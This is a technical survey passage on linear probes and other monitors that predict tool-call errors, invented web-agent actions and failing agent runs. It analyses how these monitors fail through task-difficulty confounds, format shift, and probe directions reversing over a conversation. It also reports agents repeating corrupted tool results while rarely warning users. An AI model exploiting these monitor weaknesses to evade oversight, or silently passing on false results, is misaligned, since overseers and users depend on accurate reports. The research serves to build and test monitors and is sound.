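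The gap between probes and text baselines varies by model and task. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on maths and coding problems and compared them with two text classifiers, one based on weighted word counts and the other on problem length. They chose each probe's layer and token position on validation data and ran the final test once. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on maths, the AUC was 0.84 for the probe, 0.64 for word counts and 0.61 for length. The probe's lead was smaller on coding problems with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, at 0.91 against 0.86 for word counts. With a distilled DeepSeek model, word counts were slightly ahead, at 0.83 against 0.81. It is therefore hard to guess how well a text baseline would do on web pages without measuring it.

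Lugoloobi and colleagues also used about 4,000 competition problems rated for difficulty by how well school students had done on them. One probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-Math-7B predicted the difficulty for students with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would be a perfect match). Another predicted how often the model would succeed, with a correlation of 0.64. A model's activations can therefore clearly encode how hard a problem is for people, which is separate from any decision the model makes.

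### Separating difficulty from decision

The two are easier to tell apart in tool use, because a model can find a task too hard and still decide not to use a tool.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, trained probes at the end of the prompt to predict whether a model would fail a task without tools. The AUC was between 0.89 and 0.96 across six models. It was still between 0.83 and 0.96 when calculated separately for easy, medium and hard tasks, so the probes were not just telling easy tasks from hard ones. The web-agent result lacks a check like this. However, each difficulty level still mixed 15 kinds of task, and a probe could learn to recognise those. Although the signal predicted failure well, the models made little use of it when choosing what to do next. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which it could have solved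 without tools.

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained two probes on the same activations. The first predicted whether the model needed a tool, which they defined as failing at least once in ten attempts without one. The second predicted whether the model would call the tool. Both probes were often accurate before the model had written anything. In the late layers at the last token, however, their directions were nearly at right angles, so the signal that the model needed a tool was mostly separate from the signal that it would call one.

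The angle between the probes is weaker evidence than it looks. Probes trained on few examples have noisy weights, and one of the two datasets had only 817 questions. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two noisy directions are usually close to a right angle anyway. The models' behaviour is better evidence for the distinction. On arithmetic, the four models called a tool they didn't need, or failed to call one they did, in 26.5% to 54.0% of cases.

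The web-agent study has only one label per action, "on the list" or "not on the list", so its probe could be detecting either kind of signal. Researchers could separate the two by running the agent many times on each prompt, then training one probe to predict how often the model invents an element on that page and another to predict what kind of action it is about to take.

Patching can provide stronger evidence of a decision. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) studies models that start every tool call with a special marker, so the first token shows whether the model has decided to make a call. Restoring the activation at layer 24 brought the marker back on every altered prompt. This is good evidence that the activation carries the decision, but the decision is about the very next token, whereas the web agent still has to write a thought and choose an action type before it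 reaches the selector.

How well a probe on the prompt predicts what a model will do seems to depend on how much the model writes first. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B on maths problems at low, medium and high reasoning settings. From low to high, the model's success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the AUC of a linear probe at the end of the prompt fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network reached 0.76 at the high setting, so some of the signal may have been there in a form that a linear probe can't read. The web agent's thoughts were only one short sentence long. Agents that reason at length before each action may be harder to predict from the prompt, since they have more chances to notice that the search box is missing.

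## Can probes detect errors in an agent's use of tools?

Probes can often detect a faulty tool call. In the two main studies, by Healy and colleagues and by Yeats and colleagues, the probes read activations from the finished call, so they give a warning after the model has written the call but before it is executed. The web-agent probe read activations at the end of the prompt, so it gave a warning before generation began. Errors are easier to detect once the call is written, because the activations can reflect the mistake itself. The delay usually does little harm, since the harness can still block the call, ask the user, or have the model try again.

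### The error that a schema check misses

Every tool has a schema that lists the tool's name, its arguments and the type of each argument. The harness can check a call against the schema without access to the model's activations. This catches malformed calls, invented names, missing arguments and values of the wrong type, such as a word instead of a number. A plausible but wrong value passes this check. If the agent requests a forecast for Manchester instead of London, the tool runs and the log records a success.

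Wrong values are also common. Yeats and colleagues gave 18 models 750 requests each from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. They sorted the replies into seven outcomes: correct calls, the four kinds of error that a schema check can catch, unnecessary calls, and wrong values. After they dropped the four models with the most errors, wrong values were the most frequent error for 13 of the remaining 14. Qwen3-8B, for example, got 11.2% of the requests wrong, and 57% of those errors were wrong values or unnecessary calls. A probe is most useful if it can catch these two kinds of error, since ordinary code can catch the rest.

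### What a single pass buys

Healy and colleagues built five agents for everyday calculations, such as loans, body mass index and discounts. They took conversations from Glaive, a public dataset of tool calls, removed the correct call from each, and had a model write its own. They counted a call as hallucinated if its function name or arguments differed from the original. They collected 2,411 calls from each of three models.

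The detector uses activations from the last layer only: the one at the start of the function name, the average over the arguments, and the one at the closing token. A small two-layer neural network turns these into a probability of error, so the detector is not a linear probe. The exact choice of tokens seems to matter little, since ten ways of selecting and combining them on Qwen 7B gave AUCs between 0.716 and 0.721.

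The alternative method, sampling, had the agent answer the same request three times and flagged the call if the answers disagreed. The table compares the two methods by accuracy and by F1 on hallucinated calls. F1 is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* (precision) is the share of flagged calls that are wrong and *R* (recall) is the share of wrong calls that the method flags.

| Model | Hallucinated calls | Detector: accuracy | Detector: F1 | Sampling: accuracy | Sampling: F1 |
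|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24% | 86% | 0.66 | 95% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 73% | 0.66 | 94% | 0.85 |
| Qwen 7B | 17% | 74% | 0.44 | 94% | 0.62 |

The detector's best accuracy was 86%, and sampling was more accurate on every model. Healy and colleagues compare the two methods using F1 scores that aren't equivalent, since the detector's average over correct and hallucinated calls while sampling's cover only hallucinated calls. In that comparison, the detector scores 0.85, 0.72 and 0.77, and sampling does better on only two of the three models. On Qwen, a rule that approved every call would be right 83% of the time, compared with 74% for the detector.

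The researchers set aside 20% of the calls for testing, but the results for two of the models cover all 2,411, so they may include the detector's training data. For Llama, the detector and the sampling method were probably tested on different calls, because the sampling figures add up only if about 24% of the calls were hallucinated, whereas 43% of the detector's sample were.

The detector requires less computation than sampling. Sampling requires the agent to write each call three times, while the detector reuses activations that the model computed while writing the call once. This matters when an agent makes many calls while a user waits. Sampling also misses any mistake that the model repeats every time. On Qwen, sampling caught 45% of the hallucinated calls and the detector caught 62%, although about two thirds of the detector's flags were false alarms.

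A model's token probabilities can also be used to detect errors with little compute. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, tested eight models on Berkeley requests using only these probabilities. Their best score, the total −Σ ln *p*ₜ over the call, required a single pass and no activations or training. Its average AUC was between 0.71 and 0.77 on four kinds of request. Semantic entropy, which needed ten samples, did no better, at 0.66 to 0.73.

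### Linear probes on a wider range of models

Yeats and colleagues trained a linear probe at every fifth layer on the activation at the last token of each call, using 70% of a model's calls. For most models, the AUC was above 0.80 at most layers. It was highest in the middle to late layers, so Healy and colleagues may have lost some accuracy by using the last layer. The AUC was about 0.06 higher on average for models with 70 billion parameters than for those with about 8 billion.

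The perplexity of the call did worse, with an average AUC of 0.62 for the smaller models and 0.80 for the larger ones. The 0.62 is surprisingly low. Ye and colleagues also tested the average log-probability per token, which ranks calls exactly as perplexity does, and found an AUC of 0.72 to 0.76 on models of at most 12 billion parameters. The models and requests differ, but the probes' lead over a good low-compute baseline may well be smaller than their lead over the 0.62.

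The result for any one model is also quite uncertain. Qwen3-8B's test set has 225 calls, of which about 25 are wrong. With so few errors, an AUC of 0.85 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.95.

The probes also raised many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 90% of the errors, probes on the 70-billion-parameter models flagged about 34% of the correct calls, and probes on the smaller models flagged 50 to 60%. If 10 calls in 100 were wrong, a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model would catch 9 of them and also flag about 31 correct ones.

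The mix of errors can also affect the score. Yeats and colleagues compared two models built on the same base. The AUC was 0.90 to 0.95 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general assistant, and 0.72 to 0.83 for Hermes-3, which had extra training in tool use. They found a similar but smaller gap across all the general and tool-trained models. But 37% of the Llama model's calls had a value of the wrong type, compared with 5% of Hermes-3's. Such errors may be easier for a probe to detect, and a schema check would catch them without one.

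The requests are simpler than most of an agent's work because each is a single message with a clean schema and no history. An agent often makes tool calls late in a long run, with earlier results and failed attempts in the prompt, and Yeats and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold under those conditions.

### Do the probes recognise errors in general?

A deployed agent will make kinds of errors that weren't in the probe's training data. To test whether probes can detect such errors, Yeats and colleagues trained them on one group of errors (wrong values, missing arguments and invalid syntax) and tested them on another (unnecessary calls, invented names and wrong types). They also swapped the two groups, then repeated the test with a different grouping. For many of the models, the probes had an AUC above 0.75 in both directions, and the AUC was 0.05 to 0.10 higher for larger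 models. The researchers conclude that the probes learned general features of correctness rather than signs of particular errors.

A probe might simply be detecting the programming language of the tool. Of the 750 requests, 600 involve Python tools, 100 involve Java and 50 involve JavaScript. The 14 models got at least 88% of the Python requests right, but only 53 to 65% of the Java requests and 42 to 76% of the JavaScript ones. A rule that flags every Java or JavaScript call would therefore find many errors without checking anything else. For Qwen3-8B, it would flag 59 of the 84 errors and 91 of the 666 correct calls, for an AUC of 0.78. Across the 14 models, the rule's AUC ranges from 0.68 to 0.79. The rule would also transfer between kinds of error if both occur mostly in those two languages. A probe can surely tell Java from Python, so a transfer test within one language would be more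 convincing.

Programming language can't explain all of the probes' success, though. Yeats and colleagues also ran five models of about 8 billion parameters on 35,781 requests from Glaive, all for Python tools. Probes trained and tested on these had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.98, and they did only slightly worse when wrong values were the only errors. This is the best evidence that a probe can catch errors that a schema check misses. But when the researchers trained probes on wrong values in one dataset and tested them on the other, the highest AUCs were about 0.70 to 0.75. Much of the probes' success on Glaive therefore evidently depended on features specific to that dataset.

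### Warnings before the call is written

Warnings made before the model generates a tool call have been weaker so far. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations at the end of the prompt over a few example requests for each tool. When a new request's activations were about equally close to two of these averages, the model was more likely to choose the wrong tool. On Berkeley requests, this signal predicted wrong choices with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.79 for three models.

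Most of that came from the design of the test. Each model made only 10 to 19 errors, nearly all of them on tool lists in which at least two tools had example requests. Predicting errors from this feature of the list alone, without running any model, gives an AUC of 0.72 to 0.75. Within those lists, the AUC of the activation signal fell to between 0.51 and 0.63.

Agents that work through several steps are a harder test. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) tested linear probes on agents doing simulated banking, travel, office and Slack tasks. The probes read the last layer at the end of the prompt, before each tool call. In ordinary conditions, their AUC was 0.62 to 0.70 across three models, compared with 0.72 to 0.80 for the average entropy of the call's tokens. None of these differences was statistically significant,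 and entropy has an advantage because it is measured after the model generates the call. The probes were no more reliable when the agents faced hostile instructions. Their poor scores may be partly due to using the last layer and a small training set, with about 1,000 steps across the three models.

Predicting whether a model needs a tool seems easier than predicting whether it will use one correctly. Depending on the score from their probe for tool need, Sun and colleagues' system began the model's reply with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool", and the model continued from there. This cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7%. Predicting tool need before the call is useful because it can prevent unnecessary calls, which no schema check would reject.

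### When the tool returns a wrong result

A correct tool call can still lead to a wrong answer if the tool returns bad information. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the results of three tools: web search, a second model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. When the alterations were plausible, 14 models repeated the false content in their final answers 68.0% of the time for search, 40.1% for summaries and 35.5% for code.

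The models' written reasoning often referred to the problem. When one Qwen model adopted a wrong result from the code tool, its reasoning referred to a conflict in 87.9% of cases and contained the correct value in 73.0%. Yet across all the models, when they adopted false search or code results, only 4.2% of their answers included a warning to the user.

Yang and colleagues then asked whether a model's activations differ between correct and corrupted results when the agent accepts both. For the corrupted results, they had scaled the code tool's output on arithmetic problems up or down and reversed its sign half of the time. They trained linear probes on the activation after the first tool result, before the model resumed writing, and kept all runs of the same problem on one side of each data split. The probes' AUC was 0.997 for Qwen3-30B, 0.993 for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.000 for Gemma-4-31B.

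The agent accepted the result in every one of these runs, so the probe evidently detected some sign of the corruption that did not change the answer, rather than a decision to reject the result. That sign could be crude. A negative product of two positive numbers is easy to spot without much arithmetic, and so are decimals where the answer should be whole. A classifier that saw only the problem and the returned number would show how much of the probe's performance such cues could explain. These scores are also weak evidence of how well probes would work on search, where a false result might name a former chancellor as the current one and look entirely normal.

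### Checking the call against the environment

For some errors, the harness can simply check whether the thing in the call exists. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, do this for agents that write software. They count a call *a* in state *s* as hallucinated if it depends on at least one condition that is false in that state:

*H*(*a*, *s*) = {*p* ∈ φ(*a*) : *p* is false in *s*} ≠ ∅.

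Here φ(*a*) is the set of conditions that the call requires. For example, the Python line `from dvc import DVC` requires a package named `dvc` that contains something named `DVC`. The StateMirror program infers these conditions from the text of the call and checks them against the files and packages on the machine, without running the call. In this example, the package exists but contains nothing named `DVC`, so the program reports the missing name.

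Shan and colleagues examined 4,398 trajectories of a coding agent and found at least one hallucinated tool call in 1,931 of them (43.9%). About 8% of all calls were hallucinated (9,595 of 120,801). Hallucinated calls appeared in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. About four fifths of the runs had failed, so the 43.9% figure would probably be lower for a more successful agent. More than 85% of the hallucinated calls involved a missing file, path, Python module or Python name. When the agent recovered from a hallucinated call, it typically took three extra steps.

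On 2,508 calls that experts had labelled, StateMirror had a precision of 0.94, a recall of 0.72 and an F1 of 0.82. It took a median of 1.5 milliseconds per call. The best of three language models that judged the same calls had an F1 of 0.60 and took about 18 seconds. In live use, StateMirror checked 3,829 calls and gave 50 warnings, 46 of which were correct. No probe has had nearly so few false alarms, although the probe studies used different tasks and looked for a wider range of errors.

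In 79 runs with a detected hallucination, blocking the tool call and asking the agent for a new one reduced its running time by 15.8% and its token use by 11.8%, but the number of tasks solved stayed at 48 of 79.

StateMirror missed 28% of the hallucinated calls, mostly because it failed to identify what the call required. It also does not cover calls that run but do the wrong thing, because its definition of hallucination excludes them. London and Manchester both exist, so checking the environment would not reveal that the agent had requested the forecast for the wrong city. A probe can therefore add the most for calls that pass both the schema and environment checks. The Glaive test on wrong values comes closest to measuring this, but it had no real environment to rule out the easier cases first.

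## How far can a probe's reported accuracy be trusted?

A probe's AUC measures how well it did on one collection of runs, and can be a poor predictor of how well it will do in later use. If the collection mixes easy and hard tasks, the probe can score well by recognising the hard ones. If the agent's prompts change after training, the probe may stop working. Researchers have studied the first problem mostly in probes that predict whether a whole run will fail, which is a broader question than whether the agent invented an action.

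### Stopping runs that will fail

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to save money by stopping agent runs early when they were going to fail. They tested three small models in two simulated environments. In TextCraft, the agent makes an item by following recipes that can take many steps. In WebShop, it searches an online shop for a product that fits a request and buys it. They collected 800 runs per model in each environment, with eight attempts at each of 100 TextCraft tasks and four at each of 200 WebShop tasks.

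After each of the agent's first six actions, a probe reads the activation at the action's last token and estimates the risk that the run will fail. If the risk is above a threshold, the harness stops the run. A run that would have succeeded must pass all six checks. If two checks each stop 2% of such runs, together they stop 2% if they stop the same runs, but 4% if they stop different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore chose the six thresholds jointly, aiming to keep a fixed share of the successful runs, which they call recall. The table gives the share of generated tokens saved at two recall targets.

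| Model | TextCraft, 90% recall | TextCraft, 95% recall | WebShop, 90% recall | WebShop, 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 45.0% | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 17.2% | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 26.8% | 54.9% | 41.5% |

Each probe scored only tasks that were absent from its training data, and the tasks used to set the thresholds were separate from the test tasks. The probes therefore couldn't succeed by memorising which tasks fail, but they could still learn general features of hard tasks, such as a recipe with many steps, and recognise them in new tasks.

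For Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft, the probe's AUC was already 0.86 after the first action. Either that action contained a sign of trouble or the probe had detected a hard recipe. Ruan and colleagues compared the probe with a classifier that used only the agent's behaviour, such as its token probabilities, the length of the run so far and the number of error messages. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop at the 95% target, the classifier saved 9.9% and the probe saved 41.6%. But none of the classifier's features described the task, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

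### Difficulty alone can produce a high AUC

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) give an example of the problem in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. A coding agent attempted two tasks from Django, a web framework, ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second task once. Suppose a predictor ignores what happens in the run and gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second.

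Ten of the 20 runs failed and ten succeeded, which makes 100 pairs of a failed run and a successful one. In 81 pairs, the failed run was on the hard task and the successful run on the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both runs were on the same task and have the same score, and the AUC counts each tie as half. In the remaining pair, the failed run was on the easy task and the successful run on the hard one, so the predictor ranks them incorrectly. The AUC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. Within either task, every pair is a tie and the AUC is exactly 0.50, because the score reflects only which task is harder, not which attempt will fail.

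The usual AUC, which pools all the tasks, is a weighted average of two parts:

AUC(pooled) = *w* · AUC(within) + (1 − *w*) · AUC(cross).

Here *w* is the share of pairs in which both runs are attempts at the same task by the same model. In the example, *w* is 0.18. In a benchmark it is tiny, because each run can be paired with only a few others on the same task but with hundreds or thousands on different tasks. In the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, the two runs differed in model, task or both in more than 99.93% of pairs.

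The same arithmetic applies to Ruan and colleagues' data. With equal numbers of attempts at 100 tasks, *w* can be at most 0.01. Even if a probe improved from chance to perfect accuracy within each task, its pooled AUC would rise by no more than 0.005. An AUC of 0.86 is therefore almost no evidence about whether the probe can tell a failing attempt from a successful attempt at the same task. Ruan and colleagues made several attempts at each task, so they could have calculated the within-task AUC, but they do not report it.

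Task difficulty alone can produce a very high score. On 80,036 runs of a coding agent, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues scored each run by how often the same model had failed its other attempts at the task, which gave a pooled AUC of 0.945. This score is a reference point, not a practical monitor, because nobody has a failure rate for a new task. A predictor that used only the text of the bug report and the name of the software project reached an AUC of 0.60 on the same runs. Task information was much more useful on a collection of runs by 17 models, where the difficulty rating and subject area assigned by the benchmark's designers gave an AUC of 0.83. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.806 from giving every task the average difficulty of its benchmark, even though this method can't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark.

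These results show how much task difficulty could contribute to a probe's AUC, but researchers have to compare attempts at the same task to measure its actual contribution.

### What remains within a task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested several monitors, most of which use the agent's visible behaviour, and found within-task AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run.

Their probes on activations did no better. Two open models had each attempted 500 bug-fixing tasks ten times, and the researchers trained linear probes on activations from four layers after one, three, five and ten turns. The average within-task AUC was 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2. The Laguna data came from 142 tasks with both successes and failures, enough to reliably detect an AUC of about 0.554, so a weaker signal could have been missed. The same software detected a planted signal perfectly,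 so a programming error is unlikely.

However, these probes were also weak by the usual measure, pooled AUC. On Laguna, their pooled AUC was far below the 0.86 that Ruan and colleagues reported, and only about 0.11 higher than their within-task AUC. The researchers also left out runs of more than 16,000 tokens to save memory. The experiment shows that early activations did not predict which attempts would fail in this setting, but it doesn't establish that a strong probe loses its advantage once difficulty is held constant.

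*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) suggests that a probe can score well by picking up information about the problem rather than about the particular solution, though it tested maths problems rather than agent tasks. The study used a public collection of 256 solutions to each of 128 problems, all written by the same 7-billion-parameter model. A probe on the activations at the first four tokens of each solution predicted whether the answer would be correct with a pooled AUC of 0.849, close to an earlier published result. When solutions were compared only with others to the same problem, in the 22 problems with enough failures to analyse, the same probe's AUC was 0.496, which is about chance. Its pooled AUC also fell to 0.586 by the 16th token. Bulut attributes these results to information about the problem that is still present in the early activations and fades as the model writes.

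Probes do sometimes find a signal within a single task. Bulut trained a new probe after removing each problem's average activation, and it reached an AUC of 0.556 at the 32nd token. Most of the signal came from three problems on which the model rarely failed. In two of them, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered without working through the problem. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a higher AUC of 0.740 for a probe on the first 48 tokens of answers to the same question. But a classifier that used only the words in those 48 tokens did just as well, and the test had only 73 pairs of answers.

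The negative results may not apply directly to Ruan and colleagues' probes, partly because weaker agents seem to fail in more predictable ways. Across 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.66 between a model's ability and the within-task AUC of their behaviour-based predictor. The AUC was 0.83 for the weakest model, and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Ruan and colleagues' models had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, so their probes may well have detected something about the individual run.

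The WebShop results also suggest that the probe detects more than the difficulty of the request. For Qwen3-1.7B, the AUC rose from 0.59 after the first action to 0.90 after the third. The shopping request was in the prompt from the start, so a probe that relied only on the request should have done about as well after the first action as after the third. The rise could still partly reflect the task, since some requests lead to worse search results than others, and the runs that reach the third action are not quite the same set as those measured after the first.

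Stopping an agent that is bound to fail a task saves tokens, whether the probe detected the agent's mistake or the task's difficulty. But if the probe mainly detects difficulty, not starting the run may save more, and some of the successes lost would be the rare ones on hard tasks.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared the two options by replaying recorded Laguna runs under a fixed token budget. One policy chose which task to try next, using another model's success rates and the average number of tokens each task used. The other stopped runs that looked likely to fail once they had reached five turns. The stopping policy solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks, depending on the budget, and adding it to the first policy didn't help either. They estimate that a monitor would need a within-task AUC of about 0.84 to 0.93 before stopping runs became worthwhile. These figures depend on the benchmark and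 the budget, and the monitor in the replay used behaviour, not activations. The goal was also to solve more tasks, whereas Ruan and colleagues measured tokens saved.

### Uncertainty in the middle of a run

The outcome of a run may also be hard to predict because the agent has not yet settled on an approach. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied five open models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, as agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. At every step, the study recorded the model's stated confidence and several measures based on its token probabilities, including perplexity and entropy. It did not use probes.

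At the end of a run, the model's last stated confidence predicted whether its answer was right with an average AUC of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure averaged above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Combining several measures in one classifier didn't help.

Li and colleagues attribute this to what they call path switching. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later become an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters with a student who won the Nobel Prize, and found the right person only after combining the clues. Its confidence in the first search was weak evidence about the answer, because it soon abandoned that search. On BrowseComp, one of the three benchmarks, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch, and the average was 8.5.

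To check whether difficulty explained the pattern, they divided one model's BrowseComp tasks into hard, medium and easy. Between the step just before the last switch and five steps after it, the AUC of stated confidence rose from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard tasks, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium tasks and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy tasks. The groups are broad, so tasks within each still differ in difficulty, but those differences existed before the switch too.

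One weakness is that the confidence question in the main experiments asked the model how likely its current step was to produce useful information, not how likely its final answer was to be right. Li and colleagues therefore tried two versions that asked about the final answer, using one model on two benchmarks, and saw the same late rise.

Confidence was more useful earlier in command-line tasks, with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point for three models. Li and colleagues suggest this is because commands change files and other parts of the system, so early mistakes are harder to recover from. They did not repeat the difficulty check on these tasks, so differences between tasks could explain some of the higher AUC.

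A probe might find information that the agent's stated confidence misses, but it can't detect a decision that the agent hasn't made yet. When the agent is about to write an invented action, the outcome of the run still depends on later decisions, and the agent may recover on the next step. A probe could therefore be good at detecting invented actions early but poor at predicting early which runs will fail.

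### A change of format

The second threat is distribution shift, where the data a probe is used on differ from its training data. Aghzal and colleagues tested a small shift. They replaced the JSON list of a web agent's available actions in the prompt with a numbered list and told the model to write its own action in the same style. The tasks and the identifiers of the page elements stayed the same. They describe the fall in the probes' performance as substantial, though they show the new AUCs only as curves. Steering along one of the probe directions also became less effective.

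The probe had an advantage in this test because its training data included many of the tasks. A person would hardly notice the difference between the two lists, and an invented search field is the same mistake in both. A probe that detected a general sign of invented actions should still have worked.

The drop in AUC also rules out the most harmless explanation, that the new format added the same vector *c* to every activation. That would change every logit by the same amount, making the old alarm threshold wrong but leaving the AUC unchanged. The new format must therefore have changed how invented and valid actions differ along the probe direction, or made that difference harder to detect.

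The two formats may still have something in common despite this test result. At the start of the selector, the model had just written different text in the two formats, so the activations there would differ even if the underlying mistake were identical. A further experiment could train a probe on the new format and measure how similar its direction is to the original probe's. Another could train a probe on several formats together and test it on one that was left out. If that probe worked, the original failure would come mainly from a lack of variety in the training data.

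### A change of dataset

Larger changes can remove almost all of a detector's accuracy. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, studied detectors on RAGTruth, a dataset of model responses based on supplied text. Its three tasks are answering questions, summarising, and turning JSON records into prose.

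Their first finding is another case in which pooling tasks inflates a detector's score. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its answers on the JSON task, compared with 52% on questions and 46% on summaries. Across all three tasks, a rule that flagged every JSON answer and nothing else had an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.70 for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and 0.73 for ReDeEP, a leading detector that compares how much the model draws on the supplied text and on its own memory. Within each task, ReDeEP's AUC was 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on the JSON task. A linear probe could identify the JSON task perfectly from the activations, so any detector trained on the whole dataset could easily use the task as a shortcut.

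Dubanowska and colleagues then trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The AUC of their linear probe fell from 0.80 to 0.51. ReDeEP scored 0.52, and Azaria and Mitchell's classifier scored 0.55. The linear probe transferred no better between the three RAGTruth tasks, with AUCs of 0.45 to 0.56.

The linear probe's AUCs may understate how well it ranked the answers. They are almost identical to its average recall on hallucinated and correct answers, as they would be if calculated from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. In that case, a probe that still ranked the answers well, but whose threshold no longer suited the data, would also score near 0.5. The results for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier are just as poor but do not show this pattern, so thresholds are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

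Other probes have transferred better. Obeso and colleagues' probes for invented names also worked on maths problems, and Yeats and colleagues' probes transferred between kinds of tool-call error, though less well between datasets. Dubanowska and colleagues suggest that "hallucination" is too broad a target and that researchers should look for narrower, clearly defined errors. A narrow definition makes the labels reliable, but the probe can still learn a shortcut. The web agent's probe failed the format test even though its target, an action missing from a list, was very clearly defined.

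### A change during the conversation

Even within one conversation, the direction that separates true from false answers can reverse. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a logistic regression on yes-or-no questions, using the activations of Gemma 3 27B at the word "Yes" or "No". They added up the gap between the two answers over a set of questions:

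margin = Σ [φ(*q*, true answer) − φ(*q*, false answer)],

where φ is the probe's logit. A positive margin means that the probe tends to give true answers the higher score. If the logits for a question are 2.0 for the true answer and −1.5 for the false one, the question adds 3.5. If they later become −0.5 and 1.0, it subtracts 1.5.

Researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and to give the opposite of the real answer. After a few exchanges, the margin became negative. The probe had perhaps learned which answer was expected rather than which was true, so the researchers added opposite-day examples to the training data and found a direction that worked in both settings.

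This new direction reversed as well. One test used an old conversation in which a chatbot came to describe itself as conscious. Another used a conversation in which the chatbot talked about the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. The effect was much weaker after a science fiction story, smaller in a 12-billion-parameter model, and nearly absent in a 4-billion-parameter one.

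The model's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell, from 78% to zero. The probe therefore failed on the same questions as the model, where a monitor would be most useful. A negative margin is worse than a score near chance, because it means the probe tends to score false answers above true ones.

Lampinen and colleagues used only a few conversations, chosen to be dramatic, and none involved an agent with tools. But an agent's prompt also fills up with its own earlier actions. If an agent has acted for several steps as though a page had a search box when it had none, its later activations may represent the box as real. Aghzal and colleagues cite the study as a reason for caution, but they do not report whether their probes do worse at later steps. Their prompt included at most three earlier steps, so the problem could be larger for agents that keep their full history.

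### Tests before use

The right tests depend on what the probe is for. If developers use it to choose which tasks to attempt, or which to give to a stronger model, it should detect difficulty, and a pooled AUC on new tasks is a fair measure. If they use it to interrupt a run, they need several attempts at each task and an AUC calculated within tasks.

The equivalent test for the web agent uses several attempts at the same saved page. A probe at the end of the prompt gives every attempt the same score, so it would get exactly 0.5 on this test. The test is therefore only useful for probes at later positions.

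Developers should also compare the probe with baselines that use only the text or only the length of the run. In Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' Laguna data, three simple measures of length had a higher pooled AUC than the best probe at all four points in the run, by 0.03 to 0.09. Within tasks, length predicted no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50.

The readings must come from points that a live monitor could identify. This rules out "a quarter of the way through", because nobody knows how long an unfinished run will be. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested a published monitor, its AUC was 0.63 at the 25% mark and 0.57 at a fixed turn with about the same amount of text. The difference came largely from information about the run's final length, which determines where the 25% mark falls.

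Developers can test for distribution shift by leaving whole websites, tools or kinds of task out of training, rewriting the prompt in a few equivalent formats, and scoring early and late steps separately. They should report the false alarms and missed errors at the threshold they plan to use, as well as the AUC.

Finally, the chosen threshold needs a check on fresh data, and Ruan and colleagues show how much data this takes. If a monitor stops none of the *n* successful runs in a new sample, we can be 95% confident that it will let at least a share 0.05^(1/*n*) of future successful runs continue. Supporting a claim of 90% takes 29 successful runs, 95% takes 59, and 99% takes 299. These numbers rise if the monitor stops any successful run in the sample. The guarantee also assumes that future runs resemble the sample. If they don't, Ruan and colleagues say, the probe, the thresholds and the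 guarantee all need new labelled data. For the web agent, even a new format for the action list would be reason enough to collect it.

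## How does activation patching find the parts of a model that cause an output?

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with an activation from another run, so it can show whether that activation affects the output, which a probe can't. Researchers developed the method mostly on short factual sentences, where the next word shows whether the model got the fact right.

### The three runs

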